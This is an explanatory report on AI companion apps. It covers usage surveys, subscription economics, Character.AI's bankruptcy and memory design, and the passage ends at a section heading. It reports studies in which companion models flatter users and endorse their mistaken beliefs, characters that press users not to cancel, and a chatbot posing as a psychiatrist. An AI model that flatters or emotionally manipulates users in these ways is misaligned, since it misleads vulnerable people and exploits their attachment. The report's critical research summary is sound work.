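# AI companion apps for emotional support: engagement design, disagreeable modes and emotional dependence

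## What AI companion apps are and who uses them

A companion app is a chatbot product in which one lasting character keeps up a relationship with its user over weeks, months or years. Someone might open Replika, one of the older companion apps, to talk about a bad day at work, and the next evening the character may ask how things went with the boss. Companies sell general assistants such as ChatGPT for many tasks, from homework to computer code, and don't center them on a single character. Many people still use general assistants for company and comfort, and this overlap affects how to interpret most of the research on companions.

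Counting companion apps requires a stricter definition. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) included an app only if it offered social characters with a lasting identity, allowed free conversation rather than a choice of fixed replies, and generated its answers with an AI model instead of a script. They then excluded apps whose characters have a name and a face but do a practical job, such as a "tattoo designer" or a "dating coach". ChatGPT and Claude did not meet the lasting-identity requirement. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, qualified on the iPhone, where it had a "companions" feature, but not on Android, where it did not.

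American legislators also look at what the software does. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), California's law covers systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's law is narrower, covering only systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer service bots.

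Therapy apps such as Wysa have a more limited aim. They lead the user through exercises from an established treatment, often cognitive behavioural therapy, so that the symptoms ease and the user needs the app less. Companion apps have no such end point. In practice, the two categories overlap. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) found that Replika's app store listing promises better mental well-being and that its sign-up survey includes questions about mental health. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the maker of Character.AI over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

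### How a companion is put together

Every current AI companion runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a conversation. On its own, the model has no particular personality and keeps no information from earlier conversations, so the app's maker has to add both personality and memory.

The chatbot in a companion app plays a character, or persona, which its makers set through written instructions, training or both. Written instructions are simpler. The software puts a description of the character (name, age, temperament, manner of speaking) before the conversation, where the user doesn't see it, and the model writes its replies to fit. Users often supply much of this description themselves. Nomi users fill in a series of free-text fields, while a character in the app Paradot has a job, a city, an age and a list of likes.

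Stored memory is information about the user that the app keeps between conversations and feeds back to the model. If a user writes "I saw her again today", the app may give the model an old note that the user and a sister stopped speaking in the spring, so the model can answer like a friend who knew the story.

The apps may also add a voice, a picture or a moving figure. Replika shows its character as an animated avatar in a room that the user can furnish. The character also keeps a "diary", which Rauh and colleagues think strengthens the illusion that it is busy while the app is closed. Nomi has voice calls, generated images and group chats with several characters. Court documents from 2024 list smaller details at Character.AI, including typing indicators, "um" and "uh", and pauses that imitate a person composing a sentence. Rijo remarks that these details make the output easier to mistake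 for a person's without improving the answer.

Most people start for free and can subscribe for more features, such as creating additional characters on Nomi. Fewer than 5% of companion app users pay for a subscription.

### From ELIZA to the pendant

This pattern is much older than companion apps. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in it even though it understood nothing. The tendency to attribute a mind to a program that produces fluent text is still called "the ELIZA effect".

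Large-scale commercial products came almost fifty years later. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic chatbot rather than an assistant. Its operator claims about 660 million users, but no one has audited that number. Replika followed in 2017, after its founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Half a million people downloaded it in April 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown, making that its best month up to then. Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, opened to the public a year later and was built around characters that users write and share. By May 2026 it had more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million characters.

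Nomi and Kindroid went back to the one-to-one relationship, with a character that the user shapes in detail. Friend is a pendant with a microphone that listens throughout the wearer's day and comments on what it hears in text messages. In 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok, its general assistant. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime figure.

The number of AI companion apps depends on how they are counted. One count of apps that earn money rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. Brigham and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and found 489 that met their criteria. In 2026, the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io examined 4,346.

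### How many people use them, and for what

Estimates of the number of users vary even more, mainly because surveys word the question differently, and narrow wording gives smaller numbers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. It found that 49% used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, while at most one in ten used Character.AI. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks down use by purpose and reports that 10% of all adults used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and only 4% for companionship. Those shares were 20% and 7% among adults under 30, and 2% and 1% among those 65 or over, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Women were slightly more likely than men to seek emotional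 support, but equally likely to seek companionship.

Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported a much larger figure, classing 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users". The figure is larger mostly because its definition is broad. It covers anyone who has used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which is to amuse or entertain oneself. Two thirds of the group had done that, while 32% had discussed their feelings, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. As shares of all online adults, about 9% had discussed their feelings and about 5% had turned to AI when lonely, which is close to what Pew found when it asked about the same uses.

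In the Elon survey, 31% of these users considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI. The chatbot was seldom a companion app, though. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

A British survey found a similar pattern. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults who matched the UK census. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General assistants accounted for most of this use, with 68% having used one, compared with 5% who had used a product made for companionship. These two shares presumably refer to the 33% who had sought company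 or support, in which case fewer than 2% of the whole sample had used a dedicated app. Younger people were more likely to have sought this kind of contact, and heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely.

Figures for teenagers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the children's media group Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Newspapers repeat those figures, but only a third of respondents used companions for social interaction or relationships. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California's school boards, breaks down that third: 18% of all respondents practised conversation, 12% sought emotional or mental health support and 12% played out imaginary scenarios. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on an autumn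 2025 survey about chatbots in general, also found that 12% of American teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) included younger children, surveying 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 13% did so at least weekly. Asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% of all the children named a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% named a chatbot.

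The widest recent survey is Gallup's, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI this way must also have had such a friendship. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles with one.

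In a survey of 404 regular users of companion apps, summarised in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Only 15% logged on every day, and more than nine in ten kept their sessions under an hour. Some people also use the apps for romance, including people who already have partners. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with a romantic AI companion.

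### What studies of general assistants can tell us

Most people who look for company from AI find it in a general assistant, and researchers have run several of their largest experiments on general models. A review limited to dedicated apps would therefore miss most of the behaviour and much of the best evidence. Two of the main concerns, sycophancy and emotional dependence, apply to both kinds of product. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable. It is a matter of degree, not a diagnosis, and it differs from relying on a useful tool. A fifth of the young AI users in the Common Sense census said that a month without AI would be hard, but many of them could have been thinking of homework. The 24% in the Elon survey who would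 miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" come closer to emotional dependence.

Surveys like these cannot establish cause. Young people who use AI for company report more loneliness in both Gallup's data and the American census, but this may be because lonely people are the ones who seek it out. In a longitudinal survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals. This can show which change came first, although something else may still have caused both. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so a later difference between the groups comes from the condition rather than from the kind of person who chose it. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with an ordinary language model, which they made warmer or colder in steps, and followed the participants for four weeks.

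Such results may carry over to Replika or Nomi, because these apps also run on language models and a finding about how a model's replies affect people has a fair chance of holding wherever that model runs. The products are also growing more alike. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 for behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion or signs of personal interest, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Some users also make their chatbots more like companions. In the Elon survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality.

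Findings about general assistants are harder to apply to companion apps because the users and the products differ. Brigham and colleagues left general assistants out of their study because users probably come to them with other expectations and use them differently. Someone who pays for a virtual girlfriend already wants a relationship, whereas a trial volunteer talks to whatever the researchers provide. In the MIT group's trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, only a small number had any emotional or personal conversations, so its averages mostly describe people who were not looking for a companion. Companion apps also add an avatar, a shared history and reasons to come back. Experiments on plain conversation leave most of these out, so they may understate how attached people become to the full product when they have sought it out.

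## What the subscription promises and what it pays for

Companion, Inc. sells an iPhone app, *Companion.AI*, as "Emotionally Intelligent AI". Psychologists define emotional intelligence as the ability to recognise feelings, in oneself and others, and respond to them well. A company could measure part of this in a chatbot, for instance by checking how often it identifies the mood behind a message. The app's App Store listing includes no such measurement. In it, the company promises a companion who "listens, understands, and connects with you" and urges people to "finally have someone who gets you".

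### What the companies claim

Other companies advertise understanding in similar terms. ChatReal's slogan is "AI that feels real, because it cares". Paradot's maker describes the paid version of its character as "smarter, more emotionally aware". Rauh and colleagues, who bought subscriptions to five popular apps, counted that phrase as a misrepresentation. Kindroid's makers suggest that their characters have an inner life by giving each one a social media profile with posts and pictures. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, quotes Replika's slogan as "The AI companion who cares" and says the chatbot's mood depends on what users write, how often they get in touch and how many gifts or coins they give it. Users buy those gifts and coins inside the app.

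Companion apps also advertise memory. Companion, Inc. says its characters "remember everything", while Replika's current App Store page has the more modest "remembers what matters to you". Rauh and colleagues judged several claims about characters in Linky, Nomi and Replika misleading, including a claim of "infinite" memory. Companion, Inc. also sells "deeper memory" as a premium feature, which implies that its free characters don't remember everything.

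Companies also promise that the chatbot will never judge. An older App Store listing for Luka, Inc.'s *Replika* offered "a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety", and Companion, Inc. advertises "No judgment, no limits". This is probably the easiest promise to keep, because a model trained to please users will seldom criticise them. But a companion that is "always on your side", as Replika's marketing also puts it, will support users even when they are wrong.

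Claims about well-being are the most serious, since people may act on them when they are unwell. Besides Replika's promise of better mental well-being, Rauh and colleagues quote Nomi's maker on deepening relationships and Paradot's maker on providing "support, companionship, solace". Luka, Replika's maker, lists the app under "Health & Fitness" in the App Store, but Brigham and colleagues found a warning inside the app that the companion "cannot provide medical advice".

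The companies offer little evidence for their claims. Companion, Inc. cites no study in its listing, where the only outside judgement is an average of 3.9 stars from 12 ratings. The promise of "solace" is too vague to check. Luka does better, at least in form, because Replika's website links to a page of "citable, evidence-based facts" about the app's effects. A randomised trial can test whether an app improves well-being, so the studies themselves should count for more than a page whose contents the company chooses.

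### What is free and what costs extra

Companion, Inc.'s app is free to download, but longer calls, "smarter responses", deeper memory and unlimited journal entries are reserved for subscribers. The Plus plan costs $19.99 a month and the Max plan $99.99, but the listing gives one set of benefits for both, so a buyer can't tell what the extra $80 is for. Replika's paid version adds voice calls and lets the user change the relationship to a romantic one, according to eSafety.

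Replika's prices are harder to determine because Luka sells several plans under nearly identical names. App Pricing Lab, a site that tracks store prices, recorded two monthly and two yearly prices in the United States in March 2026. The Canadian listing for Luka, Inc.'s *Replika* also has an "Ultra" plan at 114.99 Canadian dollars a year and a "Platinum" one at 123.99. Character.AI had a simpler offer in 2025, when it earned most of its revenue from a single plan, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Smaller apps often charge by the week, as the App Store's *AI Chat Girlfriend* listing shows.

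| App | Subscriptions | Sold separately |
|---|---|---|
| Companion.AI | Plus: $19.99 a month or $179.99 a year. Max: $99.99 a month or $799.99 a year | Nothing in the listing |
| Replika (US, March 2026) | $7.99 or $14.99 a month; $49.99 or $69.99 a year | "Gems", $0.99 to $19.99 |
| Character.AI (2025) | $9.99 a month | In-app purchases since early 2026 |
| AI Chat Girlfriend | $6.99 to $14.99 a week; $19.99 or $29.99 a month; $59.99 a year | Coin packs |

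Weekly plans look cheap but add up quickly. Keeping AI Chat Girlfriend's $6.99 weekly plan for a year would cost about $363, six times the price of the yearly plan.

Gems and coins are in-app currencies, which users buy with real money and spend on clothes for the character, pictures or extra messages. They make it harder to see what anything costs, and they often leave a small balance that the user can only spend by coming back. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested had an in-app currency, and all five hid or delayed the information that a feature cost money. In Paradot, for example, the user learns that the character is forming memories, taps to read them and gets an offer to upgrade. One Replika reviewer complained that "you don't even get to see what's available" before paying.

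### What 489 apps offered

Brigham and colleagues searched the two main app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend". They took up to 249 results per term from each store and had 881 listings after removing duplicates within each store. Two researchers classified the same random sample of 88, settled their disagreements and refined the categories. One researcher then classified the rest. This left 559 listings for companions meant for a relationship, or 489 apps, since 70 appeared in both stores. Two of the three search terms are romantic, so the collection probably leans towards virtual partners.

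In December 2025, one researcher tried 30 of the apps: the ten with the most reviews, ten drawn at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from everything below. The researcher signed up, went through the menus, created a character where possible, sent nine scripted messages, and tried to delete the chats, the character and the account. The team bought no subscriptions and recorded paid features as the apps advertised them.

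The team could classify 29 of the 30 apps. On 16 of them, including Character.AI, users can make characters and share them with the public, which makes these apps similar to interactive fiction. The other 13, including Replika, centre on one character or a few, often labelled a friend, girlfriend or boyfriend. The team suspects that people disclose more to a single personalised partner, but it did not test this. Of the 30 apps, 19 sold some form of better chat, such as unlimited messages, and five sold explicitly sexual chat.

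Many of the risks concern privacy. The team found privacy policies for 27 apps. In 19, the company says it collects users' conversations with the characters, and in nine, it says it trains AI models on what users write or upload. According to their store pages, three apps did not encrypt data on its way to the company. Seven apps asked about sexual or romantic interests. Eleven policies contained warnings against putting personal information into the chat, at least for users who don't want the company to process it. Tolan's makers call its characters "friends" but forbid users to send them personal data.

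The apps can also harm people other than the user. Fourteen let a user build a character from someone's photograph, and five of these also let the user undress or pose the character, so a user could make fake intimate pictures of a real person without consent. Safeguards were limited, and five of 24 apps with an adult rating never asked the user's age. When the researcher wrote "im depressed", none of the apps added a helpline link or anything else to the character's reply. The script left out suicidal thoughts on ethical grounds, so it could not show how the apps handle a crisis.

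The team inferred all these risks from menus, policies and one short chat per app, and did not measure whether users were harmed. It also stresses that its counts do not represent the whole market. The study's strongest evidence is about which features exist. Users pay for some of them, which raises the question of what the companies earn from those features.

### Who pays for the computing

Each reply from a companion app costs the company money, because the language model runs on specialised processors that the company usually rents. Twice as many messages cost roughly twice as much. Calls, pictures and longer memory add to the cost, which helps explain why companies charge for them.

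A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however much the subscriber chats. If the fee is *P*, each message costs the company *c* and the subscriber sends *m* messages a month, the company keeps *P* − *cm*. Each message reduces what the company keeps, and the company loses money once *m* is larger than *P*/*c*. With credits or advertising, each message brings in revenue *r*, so the company keeps (*r* − *c*)*m*, which grows with use as long as *r* is larger than *c*. A charge per feature, such as a fee for each picture, works like credits.

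Suppose a message costs 0.2 cents in computing. One user sends 20 messages a day and another sends 200. The table shows what the company keeps from each in a 30-day month after computing costs, but before wages, app store commissions and everything else.

| How the company earns | Light user (600 messages) | Heavy user (6,000 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $10 a month | $8.80 | −$2.00 |
| Credits at 0.5 cents a message | $1.80 | $18.00 |
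| Ads worth 0.3 cents a message | $0.60 | $6.00 |

Under the flat fee, the company loses money on anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a month, whereas under credits it earns the most from these heavy users. Brigham and colleagues found six apps that gave users in-app currency for watching ads and three that gave it for time spent in the app, including one that gave a "gem" for every five minutes. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad whenever the user opens a chat.

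Real numbers can replace the invented ones for Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration. Monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue grew from about $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. Even with a combined $5.3 million in monthly revenue, the company was losing $8 to 9 million a month.

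The declaration gives the number of monthly users as about 12 million, well below the 20 million in earlier reports, and their average use as about 120 minutes a day. Rijo points out that the company doesn't say whether it took these figures before or after it closed open-ended chat to under-18s. A small group of very heavy users may also be raising the average.

Computing was Character.AI's largest disclosed expense. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from the news site 404 Media, puts it at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it totaled $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The bill fell because the company rented cheaper processors and adapted freely available models instead of developing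 its own. The reduced monthly bill was still higher than the company's total revenue in its best month.

The figures suggest that Character.ai had too few subscribers to cover its costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, took the case as evidence against the AI business in general, which is a broader conclusion than the figures support. At $9.99 each, it would take about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users, to bring in $2.8 million a month. Computing cost about 58 cents a month for the average user, so one subscription could cover 17 users, but there were about 43 users for every subscriber. The monthly loss was also larger than the whole computing bill, so the company would have lost money even if computing had been free. Salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million in those eight months, and the company also had lawsuits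 to pay for.

Other companies seem to manage better than Character.AI. PYMNTS reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, though this is revenue, not profit. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes in *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* that Replika earns more per user by relying on subscriptions, while Chai, which has over 10 million users and about $40 million in yearly revenue, keeps costs down with smaller models. The winning bid for Character.AI's consumer platform was just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

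Character.AI's ads earned about 21 cents per user in August 2026, against the 58 cents of computing. On average, then, an extra hour of chat by a non-paying user lost money even with ads. To cover the cost of extra use, the company needed higher ad prices or cheaper computing, and it was making progress on both.

### Does a subscription remove the incentive to maximise use?

People often argue that subscriptions are a healthier way to fund a companion app than advertising. An app funded by advertising needs people's time, while one that charges a flat fee has already been paid and, like a gym, profits most when members stay away. The arithmetic above partly supports this, since every message a subscriber sends costs the company money.

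But the cost per query can be very small. Sacra reports that Character.AI handled more than a billion queries a day. Dividing $7 million a month by that volume gives about 0.02 cents per query, roughly a ninth of the cost in the invented example. This is only an estimate, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same months. At that rate, a subscriber on the $9.99 plan would have to send more than 40,000 messages a month before the company lost money on computing. If each query cost ten times as much, the threshold would still be over 4,000.

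The company also needs subscribers to renew, which matters more than the cost of a message. Its income depends on retention, the share of customers who still subscribe after a given time. A person who talks to a character every evening is presumably less likely to cancel than one who has forgotten about it. Suppose a company encourages a subscriber to send 2,500 more messages in a month, which would cost it about 58 cents at Character.AI's rate. If the habit raises the chance of another $9.99 payment by more than six percentage points, the expected extra revenue exceeds the cost of the messages.

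The incentive is even clearer with free users, for whom paying makes sense only after they like the character and then run into a limit. Linky's makers put the app's daily rewards on the subscription page, so that people who collect them see the offer every day. Higher tiers have a similar effect on people who already pay, because they make a flat fee partly a charge for use. A Companion.AI user who wants longer calls than Plus allows might move to Max, and the company would then earn five times as much from that user.

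The companies' practices are the best evidence available. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested sell subscriptions and nudge users to come back regularly. When the researchers told the characters they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked why. Replika's character asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?"

All of these apps also sell in-app currency, which rewards use directly, so they are not a clean test. Companion, Inc. is a cleaner one because all four in-app purchases in its listing are subscriptions. Yet the company advertises "streaks", which count how many days in a row the user and the character have talked. One small app can't settle the matter, but it shows that a company can sell subscriptions without coins or gems and still want people to return every day.

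The argument for subscriptions is therefore right that a flat fee gives a company little reason to want a four-hour conversation, and good reason to prevent one if its model is expensive to run. But it is wrong about attachment, because the company still has a strong reason to want customers who can't imagine cancelling. It earns the same $9.99 from someone who stays because the companion does them good as from someone who stays because leaving would hurt.

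## How a companion remembers its user

Someone who would find it painful to leave a companion has usually told it a great deal. The language model keeps none of this, so the app has to supply what matters with every new message. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and longer texts cost more, so the app can't send years of conversation and has to choose what to keep and what to send.

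### Following one fact through the system

Suppose a user writes about their sister in March, "Lena's scan came back. It's MS. I told her the right diet can fix it." The companion replies with sympathy and adds that a diet can't replace treatment for multiple sclerosis. In September, the user writes, "Lena hates her injections. Should I tell her to stop?" To answer well, the companion needs the March conversation.

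First, a language model extracts facts worth keeping from the recent chat and writes them down as short notes, such as "User's sister Lena has MS". According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may do this after every turn, and Claude at the end of a session.

The software then condenses what it has stored. Convai, a company that sells software for AI characters, describes one method in a technical description called *Long Term Memory*. Once a conversation outgrows the number of messages the system keeps word for word, the software summarises a stretch of it, including personal details and emotions. It then merges the new summary with any older ones that are very similar. A later note that Lena has started injections might join the one about her diagnosis.

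When the September message arrives, the software has to find the right notes. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *q* is the embedding of the new message and *m* that of a stored note, the software computes

similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. It does this for every note and takes the few with the highest scores. The note about Lena's illness should rank well above one about the user's favourite film. Many general assistants skip the search and put the whole list of memories in front of every conversation, which works as long as the list is short.

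Finally, the app combines the character description, the chosen notes, the latest messages and the new question into one text for the model. The model receives the information about Lena's illness just before it answers, but its reply can sound as if the companion had been thinking about her since spring.

### Where the fact can get lost or changed

The model that extracts memories may never write a note about Lena's illness. Kin's *Memory basics*, a help page for a personal AI app, says the app remembers key information, "not every word verbatim", and a mention of "bad news about L." may not look like a key fact. A companion app can also store the note but leave it out of the prompt. Synthetic Heart's *Memory Search and Management* describes an open-source companion with a setting that caps how many memories go into the prompt, and a lighter mode that allows two at most. If Lena's illness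 ranks third in that mode, it won't be in the prompt. The user can't tell which failure occurred, because in both cases the companion asks who Lena is.

A wrong note in a companion's memory is hard to notice. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used memory systems and found that, when extracting notes from a chat, they tend to keep the user's misconceptions and discard the context that corrected them. A companion might then store "User believes diet can fix Lena's MS" without its own objection to that belief. When the researchers had one of the systems, Mem0, process the assistant's messages too, it typically recorded the mistake and the correction together as a single, contradictory opinion held by the user.

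The search can also bring up the wrong memory, because a note may resemble a message without being relevant to it. A companion might, for example, mention Lena's illness in a birthday toast for a colleague. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of memories and a question about a different part of the user's life. For the median model, an irrelevant memory distorted the answer in 53% of cases. The team had searched for combinations that cause failures, so the everyday rate is presumably much lower.

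A companion can change even if its notes are perfect, because a new model may produce different behaviour from the same character description. Luka says on a Replika help page that the app combines Luka's own models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue, and that the company keeps working on memory and role-play. After an update, the note about Lena may be intact, but the character that used to ask gently about her may now answer with a list of tips. Characters can also change without an update. Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps* reports that the writer's Nomi "often forgot her gender" and that other users had seen theirs change gender mid-conversation.

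### What the apps document about their memory

Replika has two layers of memory. One is a list that users can read. The other, which Luka calls "a deeper system", draws on patterns in the whole conversation history. Users can add memories by hand, but Luka advises them to let the system run by itself, to upvote correct recollections and to delete memories "only when necessary". The details below about Nomi and Kindroid come from Cave's *AI Companions That Remember You* (2026), a comparison of apps, not from the makers.

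| App | What the app records by itself | What the user can write or change |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | A list of memories, a diary and a hidden layer | Can add, update or delete entries in the list |
| Nomi | Short-, medium- and long-term memory, with a "Mind Map" of people, places and goals | Can open, correct and reprioritise entries in the map |
| Kindroid | Long-term recall; for subscribers, also short notes about the user | Writes a backstory and "key memories" |

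Some apps retrieve memories by keyword instead of similarity. According to Storychat's *User Guide*, the user writes an entry and chooses trigger words, and the app gives the entry to the model only when one of those words comes up. Cheaper plans allow five entries per character, and more expensive ones allow up to 100. This method is predictable, but if a user chose "Lena" as the trigger and then writes "my sister", the app doesn't give the model the entry.

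Notes that users write themselves are more likely to be accurate, but they cover only what the user thought worth writing down. Automatic notes cover more and contain more mistakes, so letting users correct a list of them is a sensible compromise. However, Replika's hidden layer has no list to check, and Luka doesn't explain whether deleting a visible memory also removes anything the hidden layer has derived from it. Users also correct only what they believe to be wrong, so they would fix a misspelt "Lena" but leave the note about the diet.

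### Whether memory makes people disclose more

Replika's App Store listing advertises a companion that remembers "your people, plans, and goals" and checks in "when it matters". There is little evidence that people confide more in a companion that remembers, or grow more attached to it. In one randomised trial, memory had little effect on attachment. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) tested whether users see more of a mind in an assistant that knows facts about them, but it used language models to play the users. Memory raised the perceived-mind score by about 10 points with one model, by about 4 with another, and by less than 1 or not at all with the other two. Because the result depended so much on which model played the user, we can't infer much about people from it.

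Users' posts suggest that a companion's memory can strengthen or weaken their attachment to it. Azam, Karim and Das (2026) collected 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit forums over a year for *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*. As people grew closer to their companions, they began treating the chats as something like a diary. One user discovered that the companion had saved notes about social anxiety and the effects of a traumatic experience. The user asked it to delete everything, found that it "didn't show much empathy", and closed the account. Azam and colleagues searched for posts about privacy, so they probably found more unhappy users than happy ones.

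A Digital Trends reporter modelled a Nomi companion on a friend who had died of cancer, typing in the friend's hobbies, passions and weaknesses. After a week of daily conversation, the reporter felt comforted and had written things "that I could never say in real life". Other Nomis, without that history, didn't have the same effect. This is one person's account, and the memories that mattered came from before the reporter used the app.

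### What stored memories do to the model's judgement

Researchers know much more about how memory affects the model, and most of the findings are unfavourable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and each student sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?". The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong every time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at fault in any way.

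Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile based on that history. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Full chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
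| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a far larger effect than the full conversation. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise answers. The table also shows that the same notes about the same person had very different effects on different models. This matters for persona drift, because an app that changes its model may change how readily the companion takes the user's side, even if it keeps every memory.

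Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. Chat history alone made no significant difference, but models slanted their explanations when they could accurately infer the user's politics from the conversation.

Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, separated the effect of the notes from the effect of the instruction. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, fed them to the memory systems and then asked a model a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it received Mem0's notes. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

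They then tested the effects of the instruction and the context separately. With the full conversation and a minimal instruction, models gave in on 12.6% of the moral questions. An instruction presenting the same conversation as "memories" raised the figure to 21.4%, while keeping the minimal instruction but replacing the conversation with extracted notes raised it to 27.7%. So the instruction matters, as Jain and colleagues suspected, but the loss of context in extraction matters more.

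A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted only agreement that the facts didn't justify. Putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised such agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile changed little, which suggests that the profile's match with the user matters, not just the extra text. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

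Newer models aren't reliably safer. In the Meta study, the profile moved Claude 4.6 Opus by only 0.3 points, but Bensal and colleagues found that on the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the chat history to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 97% in their sycophancy cases, but they had also selected those cases for difficulty.

None of these experiments used a companion app. The closest is *OP-Bench* (2026), which told models to act as the user's friend. When the models had memory, their replies contained more affirmations, intensifiers and softening phrases, and the more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalise more. If the same happens in companion apps, more sophisticated memory could make a companion worse at telling its user unwelcome truths.

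When Lena asks in September whether she should stop her injections, the model may be given her belief in the diet without the reply that contradicted it. If she had answered that reply in March with "You're right, a diet won't do it", the danger would have been much smaller. In the experiments, such a retraction cut the rate for Mem0 from 42.1% to 6.9%.

The app's maker can also reduce the problem. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recall. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5%. But the summary method had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect the summaries to get worse as histories grow. A companion with years of history would need a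 better method. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction, but the app would first have to recognise such questions.

### What it costs to start again

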